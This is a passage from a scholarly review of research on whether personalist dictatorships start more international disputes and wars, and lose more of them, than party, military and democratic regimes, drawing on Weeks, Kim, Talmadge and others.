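A domestic audience punishes a leader after a decision has gone wrong, while someone with a veto can stop it beforehand. Frantz and Ezrow treat every dictatorship as having two veto players, the ruler and the elite around him. A party or an officer corps chooses its own members, so some of them will disagree with the ruler, and he can't replace them all. A personalist ruler picks people who share his views, so the elite's veto has no effect.

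Way and Weeks use this to explain how poor countries can afford nuclear programmes. North Korea spent heavily on nuclear weapons during the 1990s while many of its people starved. They cite an estimate by the disarmament campaign Global Zero that the country spent $700 million a year on these weapons, nearly 2 per cent of its estimated GDP. The average country spent about the same share of GDP on its entire armed forces in 2008.

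The same freedom helps the ruler withstand foreign pressure. He can keep spending public money on himself while sanctions impoverish everyone else, and he can blame foreigners for the hardship. But Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in 2010 that sanctions were more likely to destabilise personalist rulers than party or military ones. They suggested that personalist rulers depend on money from abroad to reward their supporters and have trouble replacing it. Way and Weeks answer that this may be a selection effect. Other dictators may provoke sanctions only when they are unusually determined and have strong support at home, so those who face sanctions are the best able to survive them. Until someone separates these explanations, it is unclear whether personalist rulers fear sanctions more or less than other dictators do.

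A veto does not restrain a ruler if its holder agrees with him. The other members of the Argentine junta could have refused to invade the Falklands, but the navy's commander was one of the plan's main advocates. A ruler who faces no veto can more easily drop a policy as well as begin one. Gaddafi could abandon his nuclear programme in 2003 without having to win over a politburo. Rulers who face no veto are therefore likely to change policy abruptly, but not necessarily towards war.

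### What each mechanism predicts

Most of the mechanisms predict more conflicts and more defeats, so evidence that personalist regimes start more disputes supports several of them without favouring one. Their predictions about threats differ more. Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down, and they give other states a reason to believe his threats. Weeks (2008) argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that scholars had underestimated how many dictatorships can generate them. The table shows what each mechanism predicts on its own.

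| Mechanism | Starting conflicts | Losing | Threats | Nuclear pursuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody punishes failure | More, at worse odds | More often | His threats are less credible, because backing down costs him little | More, if sanctions don't endanger his hold on office |
| The path to power selects ambitious men who trust violence | More, by founders more than by heirs | More often, because he accepts worse odds | He makes more of them, and his record may make them credible | More, partly for status |
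| Advisers withhold bad news | More, if he is inclined to fight | More often, and to his surprise | He misreads those of other states | No clear prediction |
| A bomb protects him without strengthening his generals | No direct prediction | More often, because his fear of coups weakens the army | More credible once he has a bomb | More, above all where he fears both invasion and a coup |
| Nobody can veto the spending | More, with more sudden reversals | No clear prediction | Easy to carry out and easy to drop | More, but programmes are also easier to abandon |

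## Statistical studies of who starts international conflicts

Studies of militarized disputes fairly consistently find that personalist regimes start more of them than other governments, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In the best-known study, the odds of starting a dispute are two to three times as high for a personalist regime as for a democracy. When the same country is compared at different times, the odds are only about a third higher under a personalist regime. There have been too few wars since 1945 to show whether the pattern also holds for them.

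### The early studies

The upshot of the 2002–2003 exchange between Peceny and his co-authors and Reiter and Stam was that, in disputes between personalist dictatorships and democracies, the dictatorship was more likely to be the challenger. Both sides used Geddes's regime labels, so every dispute that Stalin or Mao started was attributed to a party regime. Party regimes still looked comparatively peaceful, so moving Stalin and Mao into the personalist group would probably have widened the gap between the two types.

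In 2004, Peceny and Butler had the broader aim of helping to choose between competing explanations for why democracies rarely fight each other. An explanation that could also predict which dictatorships are peaceful would deserve more confidence. They favoured selectorate theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several colleagues. It starts from the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in office. If the coalition is large, as in a democracy, the leader can't afford to pay every supporter privately, so he has to provide things that benefit everybody, such as victory in war. He picks wars he expects to win and spends heavily on winning them. A leader who needs only a few hundred people can keep them happy with money even after a defeat. A ruling party's coalition is small by democratic standards but usually larger than a personalist ruler's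 circle of friends and relatives.

Unlike Weeks's argument about punishment, this theory also predicts which regimes get attacked. Peceny and Butler found that other autocracies were less likely to start disputes with party regimes and more likely to start them with personalist ones. According to the theory, personalist regimes are more attractive targets because they will hold money back for their cronies instead of putting everything into a war. They could also be targeted more often because they have bad neighbours, or because a ruler who starts many disputes will provoke some in return.

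### Weeks's estimates

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks expected juntas, bosses and strongmen, but not machines, to be more likely than democracies to start disputes. She made no firm prediction about how juntas would compare with the two personalist types. Her data cover 901,540 directed dyad-years between 1946 and 1999. Studying pairs of states let her account for a government's circumstances, since a country with a weak neighbour and a contested border has more opportunities to start a dispute than a remote island does.

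Each coefficient in the table compares one type of dictatorship with democracies. The last column is only an illustration. It shows what the odds ratios would imply if a democracy started a dispute with some other state once every ten years on average.

| Regime type | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Average time between disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy | 0 | 1 | 10 years |
| Machine | 0.17 (not significant) | 1.2 | 8.4 years |
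| Junta | 0.68 | 2.0 | 5.1 years |
| Boss | 0.84 | 2.3 | 4.3 years |
| Strongman | 1.07 | 2.9 | 3.4 years |

Comparing bosses and strongmen with other dictatorships is a better way to judge the effect of personal rule than comparing them with democracies, which differ from them in many other ways. Bosses and machines are both civilian dictatorships, but they differ in whether anyone can remove the leader. Their coefficients differ by 0.67, an odds ratio of about 1.95. The coefficients for strongmen and juntas, which are both military, differ by 0.39, an odds ratio of about 1.5. By this reckoning, personal rule roughly doubles the odds of starting a conflict among civilian dictatorships and raises them by about half among military ones, where even constrained leaders are fairly belligerent.

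### Comparing a country with itself

Saddam's Iraq differed from Denmark in who could remove the leader, but it also had different neighbours, more disputed borders and much more oil. Any of these could explain why Iraq started more disputes. Fixed effects address this by comparing each country, or pair of countries, only with itself over time, which cancels out anything that stays the same.

When Weeks used this method, the boss coefficient fell from 0.84 to about 0.30 and the strongman coefficient from 1.07 to about 0.27. The odds ratios fell to about 1.35 and 1.3. In the illustration above, a boss would start a dispute about every seven years instead of every four.

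A made-up example shows how an estimate can shrink this much. Suppose there are three groups of country pairs, each with 1,000 dyad-years. In the first, the possible attacker is always a personalist regime, and it starts 40 disputes. In the second, it is always a democracy, and it starts 10. In the third, it is a personalist regime for half of the period, when it starts 13 disputes, and a democracy for the other half, when it starts 10. In the pooled data, personalist regimes started 53 disputes in 1,500 dyad-years and democracies started 20 in 1,500, an odds ratio of 2.7. A fixed-effects model uses only the third group, because the regime never changed in the other two. That leaves 13 disputes against 10, an odds ratio of 1.3 based on 23 of the 73 disputes.

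The only countries that still affect Weeks's estimate are those that changed regime type between 1946 and 1999 and started at least one dispute in that time. The Soviet Union and China qualify because they changed from boss regimes to machines after Stalin and Mao died. Argentina alternated between elected and military governments, so it helps mainly with the estimate for juntas. If North Korea counts as a boss regime in every year, it contributes nothing, however often it threatened the South. Britain and the United States also contribute nothing to the regime estimates, since both were democracies throughout.

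The estimates probably fell because much of the original gap came from lasting differences between countries. Some states have hostile neighbours or contested borders for generations, and these may produce both disputes and dictators. Nam Kyu Kim has made this argument about military regimes, which tend to appear in states that face threats to their territory. If lasting differences do explain the drop, the smaller estimate is the better one.

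But country fixed effects can also make a real difference look smaller, because they rely on comparing years before and after a regime change, so errors in dating that change matter more. Suppose that a ruler starts 2 disputes per 100 years while his colleagues constrain him and 4 per 100 years once he is free of them. If coders date his breakthrough three years too early and he then rules for seven more, three of his ten "personalist" years belong to the earlier period. The measured rate falls to 3.4, and a true ratio of 2 becomes 1.7. Rulers rarely take control on a single date, so mistakes of this size must be common. Countries that were personalist throughout avoid this dating problem, but fixed effects leave them out.

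Quarrels can also outlast the ruler who began them. If a dictator seizes an island and his elected successor inherits the hostility, the successor's disputes make the two governments look more alike than they were. Some rulers may also become dangerous only after some years in power. Valenzuela Correa and Smith found that new autocrats seldom enter disputes, while established ones do so more often. This suggests that a comparison relying on short spells of personal rule would understate the risk from long ones.

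These problems make it unwise to treat 1.3 as the true figure and 2.3 as a mistake. The true effect might lie between them, or it might be below 1.3, since a conflict can help a ruler concentrate power and fixed effects don't rule that out.

### Scores in place of types

Weeks also ran her test with the index scores instead of the four types, and in one of these versions the estimate was no longer statistically significant. That could happen even if personal rule matters, for instance if only rulers who have removed almost every check on their power are more dangerous. But it weakens the claim that the result doesn't depend on how Weeks sorted the cases.

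A score that changes from year to year, like Wright's, is better for comparing a country with itself over time than Geddes's labels are. Under her labels, a fixed-effects study can't use the difference between Stalin and Khrushchev. With a yearly score, a researcher can ask whether a given dictator starts more disputes after he takes personal control of the security police than he did before, which is close to what the theory is about. But many of the small changes in such a score will be noise, and a method that relies entirely on changes will give that noise a lot of weight.

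### Revolutionaries without colleagues

Some of the danger may come from personalist rulers who take power through revolution. Earlier research had shown that revolutions tend to bring to power aggressive leaders who dislike the existing international order and tolerate high risk. In 2015 Jeff Colgan and Weeks reported that revolutions also often end in personalist dictatorships, and that those that did were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that ended in other forms of government.

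A violent path to power and the absence of anyone who can remove the ruler usually occur together, so it is hard to tell from cross-country comparisons which matters. This result helps because revolutionary leaders take power in broadly similar ways but the institutions that follow differ. Whether the revolutionaries ended up with a party leadership that could restrain them apparently does matter, which suggests that the path to power isn't the whole explanation. Gaddafi, who came to power in 1969 determined to remake Libya and later sent his army into Chad, fits the more dangerous combination of a revolutionary leader and no party leadership able to restrain him.

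Revolutions don't become personalist at random, which weakens the comparison. A revolutionary who pushes aside his comrades may have been the most ruthless of them to begin with. The finding also can't be extended to dictators who took over a settled state and don't want to change anything outside it. If revolutionaries account for much of the extra conflict, the average for all personalist regimes overstates the risk from these other dictators.

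### How well regimes restrain hawkish leaders

*Checks and Balances*, the online teaching chapter, re-analyzes Weeks's data and partly contradicts her findings. It uses a simpler design, with one row per leader per year and no separate rows for possible targets. In the raw rates, much as Weeks would expect, bosses and strongmen start disputes most often, machines and juntas fall in the middle, and democracies and the residual group start them least often.

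The chapter then adds an estimate of how willing each leader was to use force. A regime that restrains its leaders should start about as many disputes under a hawk as under a dove. In democracies, juntas and strongman regimes, the leader's willingness to use force makes little or no difference to the predicted chance of a dispute. In boss and machine regimes, the chance rises markedly as the leader becomes more willing to fight. The result for bosses fits Weeks's theory, but the results for machines and strongmen don't, because she expected party elites in machines to hold back a hawkish leader and strongmen to do as they liked.

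The flat line for strongmen may be less surprising than it looks. The same chapter reports that strongmen and junta leaders tend to have high scores for willingness to use force. If nearly all strongmen are hawks, there are few doves to compare them with, so the flat line is weak evidence about restraint. A regime could also start many disputes under every leader, which would produce the same flat line.

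The chapter's result for machines is harder to explain away. But its statistical model includes only the regime type, the leader's score and the time since the last dispute, leaving out the country's neighbours and military strength. The chapter also acknowledges that a study of directed pairs of countries might give a different answer. I would not set aside Weeks's result on this evidence alone, but it is a reason to question how much her result for machines can support.

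### Party regimes and democracies

The claim that party regimes ("machines") are no more belligerent than democracies has been among the most influential in this literature, and it rests mainly on a coefficient of 0.17. That coefficient corresponds to odds about 19 per cent higher than a democracy's, a difference that was not statistically significant in Weeks's test. If the standard error were 0.2 (an invented figure), the plausible range for the odds ratio would run from 0.8 to 1.75. The data would then be compatible with machines being somewhat more peaceful than democracies or considerably less so.

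The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because Weeks does not count Stalin's and Mao's regimes as machines, while Geddes classes both men as party rulers. A party regime can also stop being a machine without any visible change in its institutions, so the finding offers little reassurance about a country whose leader has recently gained power over his colleagues.

Peceny and Butler's results give it some independent support. Using Geddes's broader category, they found that party regimes were significantly less likely than other autocracies to start disputes with many kinds of opponent. Because that comparison did not include democracies, the evidence that party regimes are more peaceful than personalist ones is stronger than the evidence that they are as peaceful as democracies.

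### Disputes and wars

Some militarized disputes are so minor that they begin without any order from the capital. Personal rule should matter less for these than for an invasion, which a head of government has to approve. A ruler may also start many disputes because he expects them to do him little harm. North Korea has threatened South Korea and the United States many times since the 1953 armistice without fighting another war against either.

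A type of regime that starts more disputes therefore does not necessarily start more wars. If personalist regimes start 200 disputes and 5 per cent become wars, while party regimes start 100 and 10 per cent become wars, each type has started ten wars. Personalist regimes could have twice the odds of starting a dispute and still start no more wars than other regimes. The gap in wars could also be much larger than the gap in disputes if unconstrained rulers are more willing to escalate.

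In *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, the political scientist Ruslan Mukhametov (2026) matched 38 interstate wars between 1946 and 2007 with the type of regime that began them. He took the wars from the Correlates of War project, which treats the state that made the first substantial attack as the initiator. By that definition, Israel initiated the June 1967 war and the United States initiated the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The table uses the regime categories of Geddes, Wright and Frantz, and its numbers of wars are calculated from the percentages.

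| Regime that started the war | Share of the 38 wars | Number of wars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy | 32% | 12 |
| Party | 29% | 11 |
| Personalist | 18% | 7 |
| Military | 16% | 6 |
| Monarchy | 5% | 2 |

Party regimes started more wars than personalist ones, the reverse of the order for disputes. But these are shares, not rates, and a type of regime that was more common or lasted longer had more years in which to start a war. Personalist regimes would have the higher rate if party regimes had more than 11/7 (about 1.6) times as many country-years. That is quite possible, since party regimes tend to last longer than other dictatorships.

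The same objection applies to Mukhametov's conclusion that autocracies start more wars than democracies. He compares 26 wars started by autocracies with 12 started by democracies, but doesn't adjust for how many of each there were. He also concludes that personalist dictatorships typically start more wars than military regimes, but the counts differ by only one war.

Coding matters even more for wars than for disputes. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland classify a dictatorship as military when an officer leads it. By that definition, military dictatorships started 26 per cent of the wars, or about ten, compared with the six in the table. Two wars in Indochina are among the differences, because they count North Vietnam as military and Geddes and colleagues count it as a party regime. Mukhametov also disagrees with some of the codes. He argues that El Salvador, which fought Honduras in 1969, had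 a party regime, and that Pakistan in 1965, Egypt under Nasser and Syria under Hafez al-Assad were each ruled by one officer, not a junta. If we count those three as personalist, the totals become ten wars for personalist regimes and twelve for party regimes. On his reading, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands is the only one of these wars that a true junta started.

Eighteen wars are too few to settle which of the two types is more dangerous. Suppose that party and personalist regimes had existed for equal numbers of years and were equally likely to start wars. The 18 wars would still divide 11 to 7, or more unevenly, about half the time. The division would have to be at least 14 to 4 to be significant on a standard test. If personalist regimes started wars at twice the rate of party regimes, the test would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time. The failure to find a difference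 in wars is therefore weak evidence against the studies of disputes.

Mukhametov also found a territorial dispute behind every war that a military government began, including the Kashmir wars, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania. He infers that such a dispute is necessary for these governments to go to war. He doesn't compare these wars with the many territorial disputes that never led to war, so his list can't show how much the type of government contributed. But a territorial dispute usually outlasts any one ruler, and a lasting feature like this could have made Weeks's estimates shrink when she compared each country only with itself.

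The count ends in 2007. Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If both conflicts count as interstate wars and both attacking governments as personalist, the personalist total in the table rises from seven to nine.

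## Military strongmen compared with civilian bosses

Idi Amin was both an army commander and a ruler whom nobody in Uganda could restrain, so his invasion of Tanzania in 1978 doesn't show which of these made him dangerous. The statistics have the same problem, because military strongmen account for almost half of the personalist country-years in Weeks's data. If officers start more conflicts than civilians do, some of the extra conflict that researchers attribute to personal rule comes from military rule.

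### Why officers might start more conflicts

*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) found that states under military government were significantly more prone to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control. It was the first quantitative test of whether officers are more cautious than politicians about using force, as people have often assumed and as American generals sometimes are. Scholars have since disagreed about the reason for the finding, and about whether it matters that one man is in charge.

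In *Institutions of the Offensive*, Lai and Slater (2006) argued that a ruling party helps a dictatorship hold the elite together and keep society in order, while a military government has little to rely on except force. Military leaders are therefore less secure and pick fights abroad to rally support at home. Lai and Slater thought other researchers had paid too much attention to how personal a regime was. In their data for 1950 to 1992, military regimes were more likely than single-party regimes to start disputes, whether or not one man dominated. They also considered the leader's own career irrelevant, because a civilian government controlled by officers has the same weak institutions.

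Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argued in 2010 that the risk of war depends on the ruler's fate after he loses power. They found that military dictators and monarchs were more likely than civilian dictators to end up dead or in prison. A ruler who expects that will refuse any concession that might cost him his office, which makes war more likely.

This seems to contradict the idea that fear of death makes a ruler careful because the two arguments make different assumptions about peace. The earlier formula comparing accountable and unaccountable rulers treated peace as safe. Suppose instead that a neighbour demands a province. If the ruler gives it up, he has a 30 per cent chance of losing office, and if he fights, he has a 20 per cent chance. Apart from the risk to his office, war leaves him 5 units worse off than the concession. Fighting is worthwhile if 0.1 × L is greater than 5, where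 L is the value he puts on office. A ruler with an L of 20 gives up the province, and one with an L of 96, who expects to be killed if he loses office, goes to war. The expectation of a harsh fate should therefore make rulers stubborn under pressure, but it gives them no reason to attack a neighbour that has asked for nothing. Debs and Goemans make a claim only about involvement in war, not about who starts it.

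Weeks argues that military regimes are belligerent because officers' training teaches them to see the existing situation as threatening and force as necessary and effective. The officers in a junta can punish their leader, but they are less likely than party officials to object when he uses force. Weeks doubts that rulers start many conflicts to distract the public, because serious domestic crises are too rare to explain this belligerence. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam later studied more than 2,500 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. Those who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start conflicts, which is consistent with Weeks's emphasis on training.

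| Explanation | Source of regime types | Outcome | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lai and Slater: weak institutions | Arthur Banks's cross-national archive and Polity | Starting disputes | Strongmen and juntas above bosses and machines |
| Debs and Goemans: harsh fates | Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, who look only at who leads | Outbreak of war | Military rulers and monarchs above civilian dictators |
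| Weeks: officers' beliefs, and no one to punish the ruler | Geddes's raw answers | Starting disputes | Strongmen, bosses and juntas above machines, with little between strongmen and bosses |

The boss, a civilian whom nobody can restrain, is the most useful case for choosing between the two theories, because Lai and Slater expect him to be fairly peaceful and Weeks expects him to be dangerous.

### Combining personal and military rule

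Weeks found that personalism and military rule each raise the odds of starting a dispute, but that together they raise them by less than the sum of their separate effects. The machine, which has neither feature, has a coefficient of 0.17 relative to democracies. Personalism adds 0.67 to this under civilian rule, and replacing the machine's civilians with officers adds 0.51. If the two effects simply added up, the strongman, who combines both features, would have a coefficient of 1.35 and odds 3.9 times a democracy's. His actual coefficient is 1.07, which makes his odds 2.9 times as high.

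The size of this shortfall depends on the scale, because adding coefficients in a logistic regression multiplies the odds. On the odds scale, going from machine to boss adds 1.1 and going from machine to junta adds 0.8. Together they would bring the strongman to about 3.1, close to the actual 2.9. Because disputes are rare, the yearly number of disputes adds up in roughly the same way, so neither feature cancels much of the other.

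Proportionally, though, a military background matters less when nobody can restrain the ruler. The odds are about 67 per cent higher for juntas than for machines, but only about 26 per cent higher for strongmen than for bosses. Weeks argues that the route to personal power already selects violent and ambitious men, so military training changes them little. Another reason, from the argument about audiences, is that a junta's leader faces many officers who trust force, while a strongman has stripped his officers of influence, so only his own beliefs count.

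### Military rule in hostile neighbourhoods

Kim's *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (2016) suggested that military rule doesn't cause the conflicts both sides were trying to explain. A state with a contested border needs a large army. Its ruler gives the officers money and autonomy, and they become united enough to seize power. He can't easily protect himself by promoting loyal incompetents or splitting the army into competing forces, because he needs it to fight well at the border. The same border produces disputes. Pakistan, which has had several military governments and several wars with India over Kashmir, is the kind of country Kim has in mind.

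Kim first tested whether territorial threats are associated with military rule. He used two lists of rivalries between states. The first includes pairs of states that have had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues, and the second includes pairs whose leaders regarded each other as threatening enemies. He also controlled for civil war, income, economic growth and the number of democratic neighbours. On the first list, collegial military regimes were about three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals. On the second, they were about twice as likely. Rivalries over other issues made no significant difference, and territorial rivalries showed no systematic link with machines, bosses or strongmen.

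If hostile neighbours don't make personalist regimes more common, they are less likely to explain why those regimes start more disputes.

### Kim's test of who starts disputes

Kim then compared regimes across 849,862 directed dyad-years from 1946 to 2000. He used the regime categories of Geddes, Wright and Frantz, and classed a personalist ruler as a strongman if he had been a military officer and as a boss if he had not. The table converts his main coefficients into odds ratios, with democracies as the baseline of 1.

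| Regime type | Rivalries ignored | Territorial rivalries included | All rivalries included | Territorial rivalries and a baseline for each pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

When Kim left rivalries out of his analysis, juntas started significantly more disputes than machines, as Weeks had found, and Lai and Slater too. Adding territorial rivalries made the difference insignificant, but the odds for juntas were still 26 per cent higher than for machines, down from 46 per cent. Kim's claim that the link "disappears" is therefore a little strong for this step. The gap closed completely when he included all rivalries.

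The gap also closed when Kim left rivalries out of the model and gave each pair of states its own baseline rate of disputes. This technique, called random effects, allows for whatever makes some pairs quarrel more than others, but it assumes that the baselines are unrelated to regime type. Kim's finding that juntas appear in hostile places casts doubt on that assumption. Fixed effects don't need it, and Kim reports that they gave similar results.

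The junta ranks lower here partly because Stalin's and Mao's regimes count as machines, which makes machines look more aggressive than they do in Weeks's data. Kim partly dealt with this by repeating the tests with Weeks's scores for personalism and a different source for military leadership. Regimes led by officers still did not start more disputes than those led by civilians. He got the same result when he counted only disputes in which a state used force, and when he used a separate list of international crises, which leaves out clashes that no leader authorised.

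### Rivalries that rulers create

Controlling for rivalry can hide a real effect if rulers make their own rivals. Suppose a strongman and a constrained ruler each face 100 other states. The strongman quarrels with 20 of them until they become rivals, and the constrained ruler with 10. If rivals have a dispute every five years on average and other pairs every hundred, the strongman will have 4.8 disputes a year and the constrained ruler 2.9. Yet a model that controls for rivalry will show no difference between them, because both are equally likely to have a dispute with a given rival or non-rival.

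One of Kim's lists is especially vulnerable to this problem because it defines rivals by their past disputes. In his broadest model, being on that list multiplies the odds of a new dispute by about fifty, which suggests that the variable largely measures the behaviour it is meant to explain. Kim acknowledges that he takes territorial rivalries as given, although a dictator might start one to strengthen his position.

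The objection weakens Kim's result for strongmen more than his result for juntas. Border disputes like the one over Kashmir usually outlast any one ruler, so it is reasonable to control for them, and doing so narrows the gap between juntas and machines. The odds ratio for strongmen stays at 1.8 when Kim controls for territorial rivalries, and drops to 1.1 only when he controls for rivalries of every kind, including some that strongmen may have begun.

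Separating territorial disputes from other disputes avoids this control. Juntas and strongmen started more territorial disputes than machines did, but no more disputes over other issues. Kim uses this result to answer the suggestion that a violent political culture produces both military rule and aggression, since such a culture should lead to disputes of every kind. A defender of Weeks could reply that officers train above all to take and hold land, so their belief in force would show mainly in territorial disputes. The result is evidence against a general taste for conflict among officers, but it doesn't rule out a taste for conflict over territory.

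### Bosses, strongmen and kings

Bosses are the most belligerent type in every version of Kim's test, including the one that counts disputes per country and ignores the possible targets. In his preferred models, a boss is about three times as likely as a democracy and six times as likely as a monarchy to start a dispute. Unlike juntas and strongmen, bosses stand out in disputes that aren't about territory, so contested borders are unlikely to explain their record.

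This result counts against Lai and Slater, who expected military regimes to be more belligerent than civilian ones however personal their rule. It supports Weeks's view that constraints matter, but she found strongmen slightly more belligerent than bosses, which is the reverse of the order here. The effect of personal rule within military regimes remains in doubt, because strongmen and juntas have almost the same odds in Kim's simplest model. However, his juntas include mixed regimes that Geddes and her colleagues classify as partly personalist, such as Egypt from 1953 to 2008 and Indonesia from 1967 to 1999, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

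The figure for bosses is less certain than its consistency suggests. Weeks's estimate for them was much smaller with fixed effects than in her main analysis, whereas Kim says that fixed effects left his results much the same. The most likely reason is that her estimate depends partly on what changed in the Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao died, while his can't reflect those changes because he counts both countries as machines throughout.

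In *Trigger-happy?*, Siverson and Johnson (2018) asked how soon after taking office military rulers start a dispute, compared with other autocrats. The timing matters because military rulers tend to hold office for the shortest time. But early disputes would be consistent with both Lai and Slater's view that officers are insecure and Weeks's view that they believe in force, and a contested border could also lead to early disputes. In *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, Mukhametov found only one war that a true junta started, and argues that this is because junta members can block one another and often prefer to use the army at home. But juntas are also usually short-lived, so they have less time to start a war.

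Monarchies are the hardest case for a simple theory of one-man rule. Some kings dominate their governments as completely as any boss, yet monarchies start the fewest disputes, significantly fewer than democracies in Kim's preferred models. Debs and Goemans had expected monarchs to be prone to war because of what happens to them when they fall. Kim suggests that royal families share power through councils or have traditions that hold them together, in which case relatives may restrain a king as party officials restrain the leader of a machine. Kings also inherit their positions, so they have not had to fight their way past rivals. Both of Weeks's mechanisms, the missing audience and the violent path to power, could therefore explain the difference between kings and bosses. Monarchies are also few and concentrated in the Middle East, so the estimate may partly reflect something else they have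 in common.

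## Who wins wars and what defeat costs the ruler

Weeks claims that personalist rulers lose more of their wars and usually stay in office afterwards. These claims are harder to test than her claim about starting disputes, because wars are rare. To study how wars ended, she extended her data back to the years between the world wars.

### Counting wins and losses

Weeks also examined how disputes short of war ended. These are far more common than wars, but a state can "win" one merely because its opponent gave way to a threat. The record in wars is more relevant to her theory, but it depends on how she coded a small number of cases.

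The juntas' record depends heavily on how their wars are coded. In Weeks's data, juntas fought eight wars and lost three, a worse record than democracies and machines but a better one than bosses and strongmen. Japan fought four of the eight: the war with China that began in 1937, the Pacific War, and border wars with the Soviet Union at Changkufeng in 1938 and Nomonhan in 1939. Weeks codes the Pacific War as a defeat and the other three as draws. Alex Weisiger, a reviewer in Reiter and colleagues, pointed out that other reasonable codings give quite different results.

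| How Japan's four wars count | Wars fought by juntas | Lost | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One defeat and three draws (Weeks) | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Nomonhan and the war with China also count as defeats | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| All four count as a single lost war | 5 | 3 | 60% |

Weeks counts Germany's wars of the same period as one war, so the last row does the same for Japan's. Either change would make the juntas' record look like that of personalist regimes, as she acknowledges.

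Another reviewer, Alexander Downes, doubted that Japan belonged among the juntas, because its prime minister in 1937 was a civilian. Weeks replied that she classifies a constrained regime by who can punish the leader, and that Japanese prime ministers knew they depended on the army. Naval officers had assassinated a prime minister in 1932, and about 1,400 soldiers had tried to take over the government in 1936. Without Japan, the juntas would have fought four wars and lost two, which is too few wars to support any conclusion about them.

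Her results for bosses and strongmen are statistically significant, but they raise the same question of what counts as a defeat. Iraq's war with Iran, for example, ended in 1988 with the border roughly where it had been in 1980.

### Worse wars or worse armies

Weeks attributes the losses mainly to which wars the rulers choose to fight. Leaders who could lose office over a defeat are careful about what they start. As she told On Wisconsin, the university's alumni magazine, "You don't pick wars that you can't win." An unconstrained ruler accepts worse odds, so he would lose more often even with an equally good army, as the threshold formula showed.

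The other explanation is that personalist rulers' armies fight badly. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, developed it in an article on the Iraqi army (2013) and a book, *The Dictator's Army* (2015). She looked at how a regime promotes officers, trains troops, arranges command and handles information. Restrictions in these areas that protect a ruler from a coup also make it harder for infantry, tanks and artillery to work together when a battle doesn't go to plan.

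Talmadge compared North with South Vietnam and Iraq with Iran. South Vietnam had plenty of American equipment, but most of its units fought worse than North Vietnam's. The change within Iraq is more useful evidence because the ruler and the enemy stayed the same. Late in the war with Iran, Saddam came to fear defeat more than his own officers, so he relaxed many of the restrictions on part of his army, and those units fought much better. This suggests that the weakness comes from the fear of a coup, which a personalist ruler can sometimes set aside. Other kinds of rulers can have the same fear. Downes made a similar point about machines, which Weeks assumes have firm civilian control of the army.

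Both explanations can produce exactly the same record. In this invented example, each group of rulers fights 40 wars.

| Rulers | Wars at good odds | Wars at poor odds | Total won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained | 24 won of 30 | 4 won of 10 | 28 (70%) |
| Personalist, choosing worse wars | 8 won of 10 | 12 won of 30 | 20 (50%) |
| Personalist, fighting worse | 18 won of 30 | 2 won of 10 | 20 (50%) |

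The personalist rulers win half of their wars in both cases, whether they choose wars badly or fight them badly. But in wars begun at good odds, those who only choose badly win 80 per cent, the same as the constrained rulers, while those who fight badly win 60 per cent. Researchers need to compare wars that began at similar odds to tell the two explanations apart.

Estimating those odds is hard. Researchers usually start from numbers of soldiers, military spending and industrial strength. Desch, who argued in 2002 that regime type contributes little to victory, considers military power a better guide. Many personalist regimes are poor and badly armed, so some of their defeats may have nothing to do with the ruler. But the side with more resources sometimes loses, which is why later research turned to politics and institutions, as *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* recounts. An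 army that its ruler has weakened for fear of a coup fights worse than its size and budget would indicate. If it loses a war it had the resources to win, that is evidence that it fought badly, unless the researcher has overlooked another cause, such as an ally who failed to appear.

Wars that the ruler did not start also help test whether personalist regimes fight badly or only choose their wars badly. If bad choices were the whole problem, these regimes should defend themselves as well as other states of equal strength. But Peceny and Butler found that attackers target personalist regimes unusually often. If attackers do so because they know those armies are weak, a poor defensive record is still evidence of bad fighting, but the record is harder to interpret if they have other reasons, such as a quarrel that the ruler provoked.

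Records of single battles help more, because they can show how many casualties an army inflicted for each one it suffered. An army that loses many more men than a similar force would in the same position is fighting badly, whoever decided on the war. For now, the evidence for bad fighting is more direct than the evidence for bad choices, because Talmadge examined how armies performed in battle, while the case for bad choices rests mostly on personalist regimes both starting more disputes and losing more wars.

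### When one rivalry causes both

Egypt's defeat by Israel in 1967 doesn't separate the two explanations as clearly. Weeks codes Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, as a strongman, and he kept his office after losing the war, as her theory predicts. Downes, drawing on work by the political scientist Risa Brooks, argued that the theory's prediction was right for the wrong reason. In Brooks's account, Nasser was competing for power with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, who controlled the intelligence agencies and used them to spy on Nasser and his allies. The agencies learned little about the Israeli army. Amer sent troops into the Sinai without consulting Nasser, and his commanders misled Nasser about how ready the army was. The rivalry brought on the war and left Egypt unprepared for it. Weeks replied that Egypt is hard to code and left the question to specialists on the country.

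Brooks's theory also conflicts with the argument that personalist rulers are badly informed because flatterers surround them. She expects the worst judgments where political and military leaders share power and want different things, since each side then hides information from the other. She expects good judgments where the political leader is firmly in charge and his officers share his aims. On her view, a boss who fully controls his army should be better informed than a half-secure one like Nasser. If flattery is the main problem, the fully secure boss should be worse informed.

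### Who loses office after a defeat

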